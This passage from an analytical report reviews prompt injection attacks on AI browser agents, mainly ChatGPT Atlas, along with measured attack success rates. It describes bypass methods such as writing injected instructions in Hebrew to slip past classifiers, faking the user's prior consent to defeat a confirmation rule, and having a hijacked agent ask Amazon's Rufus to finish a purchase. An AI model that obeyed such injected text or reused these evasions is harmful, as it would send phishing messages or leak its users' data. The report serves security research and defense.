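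Willison complained that, on prompt injection, the launch announcement mostly referred readers to a safety document from July. The next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, posted a longer explanation. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes most of it. Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to put significant time and money into it. He recommended logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites", such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. But a trusted site can still contain text from strangers, such as the mailbox that most people trust even though anyone who knows the address can write to it.

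Stuckey also described a watch mode, similar to Operator's, that would pause the agent if the user left a sensitive site's tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank, and it didn't seem to switch on for either. The agent kept working after he moved to another application, although OpenAI had given financial institutions as an example of sites where it would pause. This was one person's quick test, and Atlas may have counted the tab as active because he had left the application rather than the tab. Still, Willison couldn't tell whether watch mode was protecting him, and Rehberger had similar trouble working out what triggered it in Operator.

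Willison liked the plan's system for quickly blocking new attacks. OpenAI can look for attacks across all its users, so a successful one might not work for long, though this wouldn't protect the first victims. He was less impressed by the layers of guardrails, writing that in application security "99% is a failing grade" because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

### A document, a button and an address

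On launch day, a security researcher who posts as P1njc70r hid instructions in faint gray text in a Google Doc, then asked Atlas for a summary. Atlas replied with a phrase specified in the hidden text. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that the technology news site The Register successfully repeated the attack.

The only result was a silly sentence instead of a summary. Confirmation requests and watch mode protect against unwanted actions, so a test that produced only text could not show how well they worked. Rehberger told The Register that OpenAI's controls made attacks harder, but that carefully written page content could still get Atlas to use its tools. Tangermann quotes him but gives no example of such an attack.

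Nolan (2025) reports in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that a social media user made a page whose buttons secretly copied a malicious link to the clipboard. When the agent clicked one while working on the page, the link replaced whatever the user had last copied. The attack required no instructions to the model. A user who later pasted the link could end up on a fake login page and give away a password and a one-time code. Nolan presents this theft as a possible consequence and does not report that it happened in the demonstration.

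In the clipboard trick, which Nolan groups with prompt injections, the agent clicked a button as part of its own task, and the page's code then wrote to the clipboard, as it could have if a person had clicked. The agent wasn't hijacked in the usual sense. Training a model to ignore injected instructions would not help, because the trick used none. The agent does make the trick harder to notice, since the user may never have seen the button and has little reason to check the clipboard before pasting.

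Three days after the launch, Martí Jordà of the security company NeuralTrust published *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (2025), which describes an attack through the address bar. Users can type either a web address or a request to ChatGPT into this bar, and Atlas treats any text that isn't a valid address as a request. Jordà wrote a string that looked like a link but contained a deliberate error, and put instructions inside it. When he pasted the string into the bar, Atlas followed the instructions and opened NeuralTrust's website.

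Jordà suggested two harmful versions but demonstrated neither. A "copy link" button could give people a string that sent them to a fake Google page, or one that told the agent to delete files from their Google Drive. OpenAI says its agent asks for confirmation before sensitive steps, but Jordà did not test whether it would ask before deleting files.

This attack redirected the agent through text the user had to paste, not through page content, a difference that Tangermann also points out in *Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI's New AI Browser*. Relying on the user to paste the text makes the attack harder to carry out on a large scale than leaving a comment for agents to read. When it works, though, it avoids a defense that page text has to overcome, because the text reaches the model as the user's own request.

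The address-bar flaw should also be easier to fix. Jordà recommended that the browser refuse a malformed address instead of passing it to the model, and ordinary code can enforce that rule. NeuralTrust published the attack the day it found it, so OpenAI had no time to make the change first.

### An instruction stored in memory

On 27 October, LayerX announced what it called the first vulnerability in Atlas, although the flaw affected people using ChatGPT in any browser. In SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas hit by tainted memories exploit*, the company's head of security research described it as "a standard CSRF chained to a memory write". CSRF, or cross-site request forgery, is an older web attack that exploits a user's logged-in session.

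In LayerX's account, a user who is signed in to ChatGPT follows a link to a hostile page. The page makes the browser send ChatGPT a request that adds the attacker's instructions to ChatGPT's memory of the user. ChatGPT then takes those instructions into account when the user next asks it a question.

This attack works without a model reading the hostile page, so it isn't a hijack by page content. Atlas's rule that agent mode could not write memories didn't prevent it, because the browser, not the agent, sent the request. LayerX's account implies that ChatGPT's check against forged requests was missing or inadequate, but LayerX withheld the technical details, so readers could not confirm this from the announcement.

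A memory entry lasts much longer than text on a page. The hidden text in the Google Doc could affect Atlas only while it was part of the model's input, so a user could leave it behind by closing the document and starting a new conversation. A memory entry belongs to the account and returns in later conversations, including on the user's other computers and in other browsers. Taking down the hostile page doesn't remove it. The attacker also doesn't have to time the attack, because the planted instruction can remain in memory until the user does something worth attacking.

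In LayerX's demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT to write a program. Because of the planted memory, ChatGPT added code that would fetch more code from a remote server, along with a mild warning that was easy to miss in a long answer. This was the most dangerous result of the four attacks, although LayerX did not show the program doing damage on the user's computer.

LayerX gave no success rate, and its statements about ChatGPT's defenses are not fully consistent. In a quotation reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it claimed that once the memory was tainted, ordinary requests could lead to stolen data "without tripping meaningful safeguards". In its own post, LayerX said that ChatGPT might warn the user or block the attempt, depending on how well the attacker had disguised it.

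LayerX had reasons for singling out Atlas. People who use Atlas are signed in to ChatGPT by default, so there will usually be a session for the forged request to exploit. LayerX also tried 103 real malicious pages and found that Atlas stopped only 5.8% of them, compared with 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. LayerX sells browser security and benefits from such results, but the gap is very large. The test measured how easily a user might reach a hostile page, not how well the model resists instructions once it reads one.

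If agent mode could not read memories, a planted entry would have affected ChatGPT's answers but not the agent that clicked and typed. LayerX's demonstration is consistent with this, since it involved only a written answer. LayerX did not show a stored instruction reaching an agent with posting access. Such an instruction would be much more useful for spreading an attack, because the agent could act on it across sessions.

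### An AI model trained to attack the agent

None of the four launch-week demonstrations made Atlas post a comment or send a message, but OpenAI, in its own testing, found an attack that did.

In November, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported that attackers had not yet adopted the technique to any significant extent. The company offered rewards to researchers who found a realistic way to expose a user's data. An attack that only made the agent publish a stranger's text could spread, but it might not qualify for a reward because it needn't expose any data.

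OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published on 22 December 2025, describes an AI model the company built to find such attacks first. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that leads to success. An attempt succeeded if it got the browser agent to do something harmful that the attacker had chosen in advance, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction.

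The attacker drafts a payload and sends it to a simulator. The simulator predicts how the browser agent would behave if it encountered the payload, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses that record to revise the payload, then runs the simulation again. It can repeat this several times before settling on a final version.

The record is more useful than a pass or fail result because it might show, for example, that the agent read the instruction and dismissed it as irrelevant, or that it began to comply and stopped at the fourth step. OpenAI's own attacker can therefore learn more from a failed attack than a criminal testing the public product can, because OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning.

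OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because an agent may have to take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether an attack has worked, and this kind of training can handle a reward that arrives only at the end. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attacks had produced simple failures, such as making the agent output a set phrase or misuse a tool once, while its own automated attacker could steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI said the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

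OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against the attacks that still succeeded, teaching them to ignore the payload and continue with the user's task. By the time of the post, it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve the monitors and the model's written safety instructions.

OpenAI does not report how often the attacker succeeded before or after this update, how many attacks it found, or whether the more cautious agent became worse at ordinary tasks. For Operator, OpenAI had published the share of injections that its monitor caught and the number of false alarms. Without comparable figures for Atlas, nobody outside the company can tell how much the update helped. A useful test would be to train the attacker again on the updated agent and report how often it still succeeded. If the attacker soon found new attacks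 that worked as well as the old ones, the update would have blocked particular attacks without making the agent much harder to hijack.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, doubted that the method could solve the basic problem. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that AI-based searches can catch "obvious failures", but he wanted clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they follow. "Obvious" is too dismissive if OpenAI's attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed. But Eriksen is right that the training doesn't fix the underlying weakness, because the agent still receives a stranger's text in the same input as the user's request.

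OpenAI largely conceded this, writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that firm guarantees are hard to give. It hoped instead to find attacks before criminals did and to make them steadily harder to carry out. It cited its access to the model's inner workings and its large supply of computing power as advantages, and expected its own attacker to improve as language models did. But outsiders will also have better models to attack with, and they need only one payload that OpenAI has missed.

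### The resignation email

OpenAI published one of the attacks its model found. The attacker places a malicious email in the user's inbox. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent comes across the email and treats its instructions as authoritative. It sends a resignation letter to the user's CEO and never writes the out-of-office reply.

In the same post, OpenAI gives users three pieces of advice, two of which would not have helped here. It suggests running the agent logged out when a task doesn't need an account, but this task needed the mailbox. It also suggests making specific requests rather than broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", but asking for an out-of-office reply is already specific.

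The remaining advice is to review confirmation requests carefully. OpenAI says it designs its agents to ask before sending an email, but it does not say whether this one asked before sending the resignation. If it did, the user could probably have stopped the letter, since few people expecting a holiday message would approve a resignation. If it did not, the attack also got past the last safeguard before sending. A user might well approve a less alarming message, such as a short note to a colleague with a link in it, and an attacker who wanted to spread a payload would have good reason to use one.

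The payload arrived by email, and the agent also used email to send the resignation letter the attacker had chosen. This was not reseeding, since OpenAI does not report that the letter contained the payload or that anyone else's agent read it. The letter went to only one person, whereas in Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, a later attack that began in a thread on X made Atlas message its user's entire WhatsApp contact list.

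## ChatGPT Atlas and the X comment that messaged a user's contacts

On 5 August 2026, Michael Bargury and Stav Cohen of Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. In one attack, a comment on X led Atlas to message everyone in its user's WhatsApp contact list. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) called the attack "worm-like", after programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Whether the attack was worm-like depends on what the messages contained and what happened after they arrived.

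### A newsletter sign-up that ended in WhatsApp

In Zenity Labs' demonstration, the user asks Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter from a thread on X. A comment in the thread sends the agent to a website the researchers built to look like part of the sign-up. Instructions on that site direct it to WhatsApp Web, where the user is already signed in. Atlas reads the contact list and sends every contact a phishing message.

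The comment only had to lead Atlas to the website that held the payload, so a moderator at X would not have found the payload by reading the comment. The calendar invitation that hijacked Comet had to go to a particular person, but a comment under a popular post can reach any user whose agent reads the thread. It will only work on users who ask for something that fits the attacker's story.

Zenity calls its method intent collision. The attacker presents a harmful action as a step toward what the user wants, and the agent combines the two into one plan. Here, the website made sending the messages look like part of signing up for the newsletter. In a cruder attack, the attacker tells the model to abandon the user's task, and a well-trained model has a fair chance of recognizing that instruction as an attack. In an intent collision, the agent detects no conflict because following the website's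 instructions seems to be the way to finish the task. Rehberger's bug report had worked on Operator in much the same way.

On Atlas, intent collision took many revisions and never got the agent to press Amazon's purchase button. These results don't support the claim in *Pwning Agentic Browsers with PleaseFix* (Cohen and Bargury, 2026) that it is "a universal technique".

### Four safeguards that relied on judgment

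Zenity Labs describes Atlas as the most hardened agentic browser it has tested. A simple page of instructions had been enough to hijack Comet, but Atlas labeled the same kind of page a demonstration hacking site and refused to continue. The label came from a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. The researchers noticed that Atlas was more likely to continue on a laptop than on a larger screen. They worked out that the classifier checked only the part of the page on display, so it could miss a pattern visible only in the whole page.

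A separate classifier looked for wording typical of prompt injection. It worked much better in English than in other languages, and the researchers wrote their instructions in Hebrew, as NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports.

When Atlas reached WhatsApp, a ribbon in its window turned from blue to red and the agent stopped without explanation. The researchers first thought the site was banned, but further tests showed that Atlas could act on WhatsApp in other circumstances. They concluded that another classifier was checking whether the user meant to go there. After they tied the messages more closely to the user's request, the classifier let the agent continue.

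The remaining safeguard was a rule in Atlas's standing instructions that told the model to ask the user before sending a message. The researchers got past it with text that seemed to give the user's consent in advance and described the exercise as a test. Asking for confirmation protects users only if they answer themselves, but here the model decided whether the user had already agreed. If the browser's own code had held the message until the user clicked a button, text on the website could not have bypassed the check.

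Zenity Labs published a sample of that text, which reads like a request typed by the user, but does not say whether the researchers typed it during testing or placed it on the website. It says its video shows the complete attack, starting from the newsletter request. The ribbon stayed red while Atlas sent the messages, so anyone watching the window would have seen a warning, but it did not stop the agent.

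The post gives no success rate for the finished attack and no dates for the tests. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had released a version of the agent trained to resist the attacks its own automated attacker had found. Zenity Labs reported the WhatsApp attack on 11 January 2026, so it may have tested either that version or an earlier one.

### What the contacts received

The post includes a picture of the message, but its text describes it only as a phishing message. The Indian Express reports that Atlas sent the contacts instructions to sign up for the newsletter too. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* gives the same account and adds that the behavior therefore spread from one user to their contacts. Both articles cite Bargury's comments to WIRED. NDTV, citing WIRED's report, says the payload told Atlas to send every contact the same message. It mentions no further spread.

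If the two more specific accounts are right, the message probably contained a link, since the contacts would otherwise have had trouble finding the newsletter. The link may well have led to the same website, which held the payload. In that case, Atlas sent out a link to the text that had hijacked it, and any agent that later read the message could have followed the link. This would be reseeding, or very close to it. But none of these accounts explicitly mentions a link to the payload. If the link led to an ordinary fake login page instead, the attack was conventional phishing, except that an agent sent the message.

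None of them reports a second hijack either. For the payload to spread to another agent, one of the contacts would have had to ask a browser agent to handle the message or the sign-up, and that agent would have had to follow the payload too. Zenity Labs does not report that this happened, or that any of the contacts used a browser agent. A contact who opened the link on a phone might have been puzzled or fooled by the website, but there would have been no agent to hijack.

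Zenity also doesn't claim that the attack reproduced itself. Its post uses the word "spread" for the phishing messages sent from the victim's account, which the researchers wanted to look as if they came from someone the contacts trusted. Cohen and Bargury summarize the result as "phishing your friends over WhatsApp". *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), the abstract of another talk, also mentions only phishing. If the researchers had built a working worm, they would very likely have mentioned it in a conference abstract.

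Atlas recruits another agent, Amazon's shopping assistant, in the other Atlas attack, not in the one that uses the X comment. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* introduces the Atlas attacks with the heading "Agents recruiting agents for bad", which could give the wrong impression.

Gulf News therefore claims more than the evidence supports. "Worm-like" fairly describes the design if the message linked back to the payload, but the demonstration involved one hijacked agent, with no reported spread to another. That is not enough to estimate a reproduction number.

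The sending still went well beyond the earlier cases. Operator had changed one status, and Comet had posted one reply in a thread. Atlas messaged a whole contact list, which The Indian Express puts at dozens of people, and each of them received the message from someone they knew. An attacker who did want to spread a payload further would get dozens of chances from a single hijack.

### The purchase that Rufus completed

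The other attack on Atlas also began with a comment on X and an ordinary request. Zenity Labs directed the agent to Amazon, where it put a tablet in the user's cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It stopped at the final purchase button, and the researchers spent a couple of days trying to get it to click but failed every time.

They concluded that OpenAI had written this limit into Atlas's code. They inferred this from the agent's behavior, and their earlier suspicion of a fixed block on WhatsApp had been wrong. But the methods that had defeated four other safeguards failed here, so a limit in code seems the most likely explanation.

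Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, can place an order from the customer's cart. Atlas messaged Rufus as if it were the customer and asked it to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. The attack didn't require hijacking Rufus, because the request came through the customer's logged-in session and looked like any other. Rufus then replied that an Xbox would arrive on Monday, though the order was for a tablet. SC Media (2026) reports that Atlas persuaded Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox, but this looks like a misreading of Rufus's mistake.

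OpenAI's limit prevented Atlas from pressing a button, but Amazon offered another way to buy the tablet. A browser maker that stopped its agent from pressing "Send" to prevent unauthorized posts could have the same problem, because the agent might ask a messaging site's own assistant to send the text. The site is better placed to prevent this. Amazon, for example, could require customers to use their phones to approve any order to a new address. The disclosure timeline in the Zenity Labs post lists reports to OpenAI but none to Amazon.

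Two AI systems took part in this attack, but the hijack did not spread from one to the other. Atlas asked Rufus to place an order but did not send it the payload, and Rufus did not pass anything on.

OpenAI apparently used code to prevent unauthorized purchases but relied on the model's judgment to prevent unauthorized messages. The stronger protection for purchases is understandable, since a fraudulent purchase immediately costs the user money. But an attack that spreads would do so through messages, which had the weaker protection.

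### Results for the other four browsers

Zenity's name for these attacks, PleaseFix, comes from ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades someone to paste a harmful command into their own computer. In PleaseFix, the agent takes that person's place. Zenity introduced the name on 3 March 2026 with its attacks on Comet. By August, it had found more than 20 flaws across the five products, according to The Indian Express. These are the main results that Zenity reports for the browsers other than Atlas:

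| Browser agent | Accounts and data | The user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Copied Gmail messages, shared the user's whole Google Drive, and took over Slack, X and Claude accounts | No result listed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Took over a 1Password account | Read local files and gave the attacker control of the machine |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account | Gave the attacker control of the machine |
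| Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | Leaked the user's browsing history | Corrupted a database |

The attack on Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, began with a malicious email and a request to summarize the inbox. It worked even in the mode that is supposed to ask the user before acting. SC Media reports that the researchers also made the extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge. If so, Atlas and Claude in Chrome both wrote to other people on an attacker's behalf in the study. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes the stolen mail and the account takeovers but not these emails, so it is unclear who would have received them or what they said.

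Comet could read local files directly, but the other results in the last column relied on programs running on the user's machine. Developers often run databases and other tools that accept requests from the same computer with few checks, assuming that outsiders cannot reach them. A browser agent on that computer can reach these programs if nothing blocks it. Gemini and Edge tried to block this access, but Zenity says it quickly got around both blocks.

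Another technique planted false entries in the browser's history. An agent that can read the history may treat those entries as facts about the user. Like the memory entry in LayerX's attack on ChatGPT, they can influence the agent long after the user has left the hostile page, because they remain until the user clears them. Planted entries caused the server deletion and the browsing history leak in the table, and also led Atlas to give the attacker access to a private GitHub code repository. SC Media says instead that Atlas made private repositories public.

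According to SC Media, Chrome with Gemini was the only one of the five to do well. The researchers could not get it to interfere with the user's local files and had difficulty getting it to open a malicious address. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the deleted servers and the attacker's control of the machine. Zenity Labs, by contrast, considered Atlas the most hardened. Readers cannot rank the browsers from the study, because Zenity publishes no success rates and describes different attacks for different browsers.

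Zenity had a clear interest in alarming results. It sells security for AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding in the same week as the talk, as CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* notes. But Google paid for its findings and OpenAI acknowledged the risk, so the demonstrations were probably not grossly exaggerated.

### Patches, closed reports and OpenAI's update

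Some of the companies issued patches, while others told Zenity that the agents were working as intended, according to CTech. Only Google patched every flaw Zenity had reported to it, and it paid the researchers $1,000, according to SC Media. The other companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not consider them worth fixing. SC Media does not specify which company gave which answer.

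Perplexity blocked Comet's agent from local files in January and patched the block in February, after Zenity Labs found a way around it. Zenity now says it got around the block twice, by writing the address in different ways. The patch it confirmed in February apparently did not fully fix the block, even though the block was enforced in code.

Anthropic received its first report on 27 December 2025, according to Zenity Labs. The report was closed a month later as "Informative", a label for reports that may be useful but do not require a fix. The researchers had sent a second report on 12 January, about the account takeovers. HackerOne, the service that handles such reports for Anthropic, closed it the next day as a duplicate, and Anthropic later called it ineligible for its disclosure program. Zenity Labs says the weaknesses were still present when it published in August.

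OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report on 17 February 2026. In its reply, quoted by Zenity Labs, it wrote of "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was working on resistance to such attacks. When the findings became public in August, a spokesperson said, "Earlier this year, we deployed an update to address the issue", The Indian Express reports. The company added that the same protections covered the browser features in its new ChatGPT app.

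SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (2026), however, reported that the flaws "remain unpatched". It follows Zenity Labs' argument that no patch exists because the weakness is part of the design, since an agentic browser has to read pages and act on them. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, because an update could have stopped the WhatsApp attack as Zenity wrote it but left the agent open to a new version.

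Zenity Labs does not say whether it repeated the WhatsApp attack after OpenAI's update, and OpenAI's statement includes no test results. The update may have worked well, but the public has only that statement as evidence. A second test, like the ones Brave ran on Comet, would have shown how much the update achieved.

Bargury told CTech, "This is not a bug we can patch away." The companies that declined to fix the behavior seem to hold a similar view, but they differ with Zenity on what should follow from it. Zenity wants browser makers to put fixed limits in code and to assume that an attacker will turn the agent against its user. It also advises users to give the agent only the access the task needs and to watch it work.

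### The closure of Atlas

Zenity presented its findings four days before Atlas was scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI had announced the closure about a month before the shutdown date. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the decision as part of a plan to merge ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding tool Codex into one desktop app. The Wall Street Journal had reported on that plan in March. Neither The Next Web's article nor OpenAI's notice to users gives prompt injection as the reason.

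The agent's work moved partly to the new desktop app, which has a built-in browser that can visit sites, log in to accounts and download files. The app also has a separate cloud browser, where agents carry out tasks on OpenAI's servers, much as Operator did. People who prefer Chrome can use a ChatGPT extension or sidebar where OpenAI offers one.

The new app may have dropped some of the limits on Atlas's agent, which could not download files or use saved passwords. OpenAI lists downloads and support for account logins among the new app's improvements for agentic work. The Next Web reports that the app also has a password manager and autofill, but does not say whether the agent can use them. If it can, a hijacked agent could sign in to accounts that the user had not opened.

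Users could not carry their logged-in sessions from Atlas into another browser, so those who chose the desktop app had to sign in again. A Chrome extension can start with whatever sessions the user already has there, which for many people would include WhatsApp Web or email. Zenity's five-browser study covers neither the new app nor the ChatGPT extension.

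## How often these attacks succeed and what lowers the rate

Zenity's researchers revised their attacks until they worked, so their results show what can happen to a browser agent but not how often it would. Other teams have run similar attacks many times and measured success rates from about 1% to 100%. The rates vary partly because the agents differ and partly because the teams defined success differently.

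### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured how often an agent began to follow a payload separately from how often it finished what the attacker wanted. The team, most of it at Meta, was dissatisfied with earlier tests because some let the attacker control the whole page and others counted it as a success if the agent merely printed a phrase. In WASP, the attacker is an ordinary member of a site who can write a post, a comment or an issue but can't change the page's layout or anyone else's words.

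The team ran private copies of two sites, a forum like Reddit and the code-hosting service GitLab. In each test the user gave the agent an easy task, such as commenting on a post, and the payload told the agent to go to another page first and do something harmful there. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Several required the agent to use its posting access to publish a new post, insult someone in a comment, or send a private message with a dubious credit offer. None required the agent to publish the payload itself.

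The team combined each goal with two user tasks and wrote two versions of the payload, one for an attacker who knew the user's task and one for an attacker who didn't. That makes 84 cases per model, which fits the published percentages:

| Model | Began to follow the payload | Finished the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% |
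| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |

Most hijacked agents failed to complete the attack. In a later version of the paper, Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence", protection that disappears as agents improve. There may already be signs of this in the table, where o1 finished about one in five of the attacks it began, while the other models finished between one in 14 and one in 21.

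The low figures in the right-hand column are a poor guide to current products, because all five models are now old and Atlas has since completed Zenity's WhatsApp attack, which ran across three websites. The left-hand column is also out of date, since developers have trained later models to resist payloads. The table doesn't cleanly rank the models either, because the team ran them in different agent software. Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models make up the table, but it released the benchmark's code so that others could repeat the tests.

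### Higher rates from shorter attacks

Shapira and colleagues report much higher rates, between 80% and 100%. They built a travel website, posted payloads there as comments, and asked agents to do ordinary tasks such as summarizing a page. A trial counted as a success if the agent followed the payload's instructions. Payloads meant to stop the agent's work or send it to another site succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, and those meant to steal a local file or post on social media succeeded in 80% to 100%.

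The repeated trials behind these rates used only Browser Use, an open-source agent that opens a fresh browser on the user's computer, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that the rates apply to four agents. The team ran 20 trials for each combination of payload and model, and reworded some payloads to suit a particular model. Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error, so 16 successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

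Shapira and colleagues describe individual demonstrations against Operator but give no success rate. In one, a user who was signed in to the travel site asked for a summary, said they were going for coffee, and told Operator to handle the job "end-to-end". A payload on the page then led Operator to post an embarrassing comment from the user's account without asking first. The researchers found it much harder to make Operator post without confirmation when the user hadn't given that instruction. Rehberger had also found the confirmation step an obstacle. A user who tells Operator to work without interruption can therefore weaken the safeguard that stops most unauthorized posts, without knowing that the page contains an attack.

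Wang and colleagues ran the largest set of trials, measuring how often an agent carried private data from one site to another. In each run, the user first gave the agent a task on a page with personal details, such as an airline account. The user then asked for ordinary writing on a second page, such as a reply to a Reddit comment. A payload in the post or comment contained an instruction to include one of the details the agent had just seen. The team counted an attack as successful only if the data the agent wrote exactly matched the data the payload specified.

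Wang and colleagues paired ten kinds of page containing private data with five kinds of page to write on, for a total of 50 pairings. They ran three open-source browsers 100 times on each pairing. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand and ran each only three times per pairing, testing Comet with three different models. Very little can be learned about any one pairing from three runs, but the totals are informative. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. Comet's rate was between 61% and 67%, depending on the model.

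These rates are far above WASP's completion rates, even though the models are newer. The main reason is probably that the attack is shorter. The agent already had the private data in its history and was about to write on the page, so the payload only had to change what it wrote. In Brave's attack on Comet, the agent had to visit an account page, a login page and a mailbox before it replied. We can't infer from the 66% how often an attack as long as Brave's would work.

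When a user asks an agent to write a comment, a stranger's text on the same page can often determine part of what the comment says.

Attacks also seem to succeed more often when the attacker controls more of the page. On Google Forms, where the attacker had written the whole form, Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs. On X, Discord, GitHub and Reddit combined, where the attacker controlled only a post or a message, it leaked the data in 70 of 120 runs. But forms are meant to collect information, so a leak there may also look more like part of the task.

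Wang and colleagues used an AI model to generate most of the test pages, which might have made the attacks easier. To check this, they repeated the test on saved copies of real pages in BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers, and the leak rates still ranged from 40% to 100%.

### Two tests without a rate

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) assumed that some payloads will get through and asked what the browser still prevents. In January and February 2026, they tested seven products on pages they had made. Four could read a frame from another site embedded in the page: Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Brave's Leo, Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI mode could not.

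On Atlas, the researchers stole text in two ways. A page made the agent copy text from a frame that belonged to another site, and a frame made it copy text from the page around it. The second is more worrying because advertisements are often frames of this kind. The same simple payloads failed on the other three browsers, whose models refused to follow instructions in a page. The researchers tested what each agent could do, and the paper gives no success rates.

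The researchers reported their findings to every company more than 60 days before publishing. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. OpenAI's objection has some force because, in the basic test of whether an agent would act on text in a page, the user's own request told the agent to follow the page's instructions, and few victims would make such a request. But the study examined what happens after a payload succeeds, and others, including Zenity in its January report to OpenAI, had already shown that payloads can succeed.

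Microsoft supported the Washington work with gifts, and its Edge browser was one of the more restrictive products tested. In the tests, Copilot could read several open tabs at once but could not type on a page. Zenity later reported that Copilot in Edge had corrupted a database on the user's computer, so either Microsoft had since given the agent more abilities or the two teams tested different modes.

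LayerX tested six tools, among them Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Chrome extension. The user opened a hostile page and asked the agent to solve a puzzle on it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, which led the agent to act as if normal rules did not apply. The puzzle's last step sent the agent to the user's GitHub repository to copy credentials. All six handed over the test credentials.

"Six out of six" counts products, and LayerX doesn't say how many times it tried each one, so the attack may work nearly every time or may have worked only once per tool. The user also had to visit the attacker's page and ask the agent to play, which is much less common than asking for a summary of a thread. LayerX lists the flaw as fixed in Atlas, says Perplexity closed or ignored its report, and says Anthropic's patch failed. The other three companies did not respond.

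LayerX, which published the test in June 2026, sells a browser security product and has since announced its acquisition by Akamai. It benefits if companies think browser agents need outside protection, so readers have reason to want the number of attempts. LayerX did not publish that number, though it could easily have done so.

### One attempt and an attacker who adapts

A low success rate protects one user on one occasion. It does much less against an attacker who can try again. If a payload works with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *n* attempts is

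1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, fifty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one hijack. If an attacker leaves a comment on a popular thread, each agent that reads it counts as another attempt. These attempts are not fully independent, since many users run the same product, and a version that ignores a payload once will probably ignore it again. The formula therefore overstates what one unchanged comment can achieve against one product, although attackers can change the comment.

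Wang and colleagues measured how much difference rewriting the payloads makes. They had an AI model produce many variations of handwritten payloads, then tested each one on the full two-stage task in a real browser. Another model scored each result and explained why the attempt had failed or succeeded, and the best variations became the starting point for the next round. The attacker only needed to be able to run the browser and watch it, without knowing how it worked internally.

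Rewriting the payloads raised the success rate most where the agent had best resisted the hand-written ones. In BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, hand-written payloads on Reddit pages succeeded in about 20% of runs on average, and rewritten ones in about 54%. For data from a recruiting portal, the rate rose from 3% to 49%, so a test using only hand-written payloads would have made this combination look nearly safe.

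Rewriting the payloads didn't always help. In VisualWebArena, an older research agent, hand-written payloads already succeeded almost every time on GitHub pages when the model was o3. The rewritten ones did somewhat worse there, and the success rate for airline data fell from 100% to 76%. Wang and colleagues did not try the method on Comet or Atlas because each attempt would have taken manual work. The 66% rate for Atlas therefore comes from payloads that nobody had tuned to it.

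Nita-Rotaru and Oprea make the same criticism in *MUZZLE*, a framework that automates such attacks. They argue that tests with fixed attack templates and hand-picked payload locations miss the adaptive attacks that agents will meet in practice. The criticism applies to WASP, whose payloads followed a few fixed patterns. Evtimov and colleagues acknowledged that WASP's attacks were low-effort and called on security researchers to build stronger ones. OpenAI tried to do this internally with an automated attacker that revised its payloads in a simulator.

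These tests also don't measure how often agents encounter payloads on the live web, because all the teams used pages they had built or copied. A user is harmed only if someone puts a payload on a page that an agent reads, the agent starts following it, and the agent finishes. Finding payloads on public pages would establish only the first condition. In WASP, most agents that started following a payload caused no harm.

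### What training and warnings achieve

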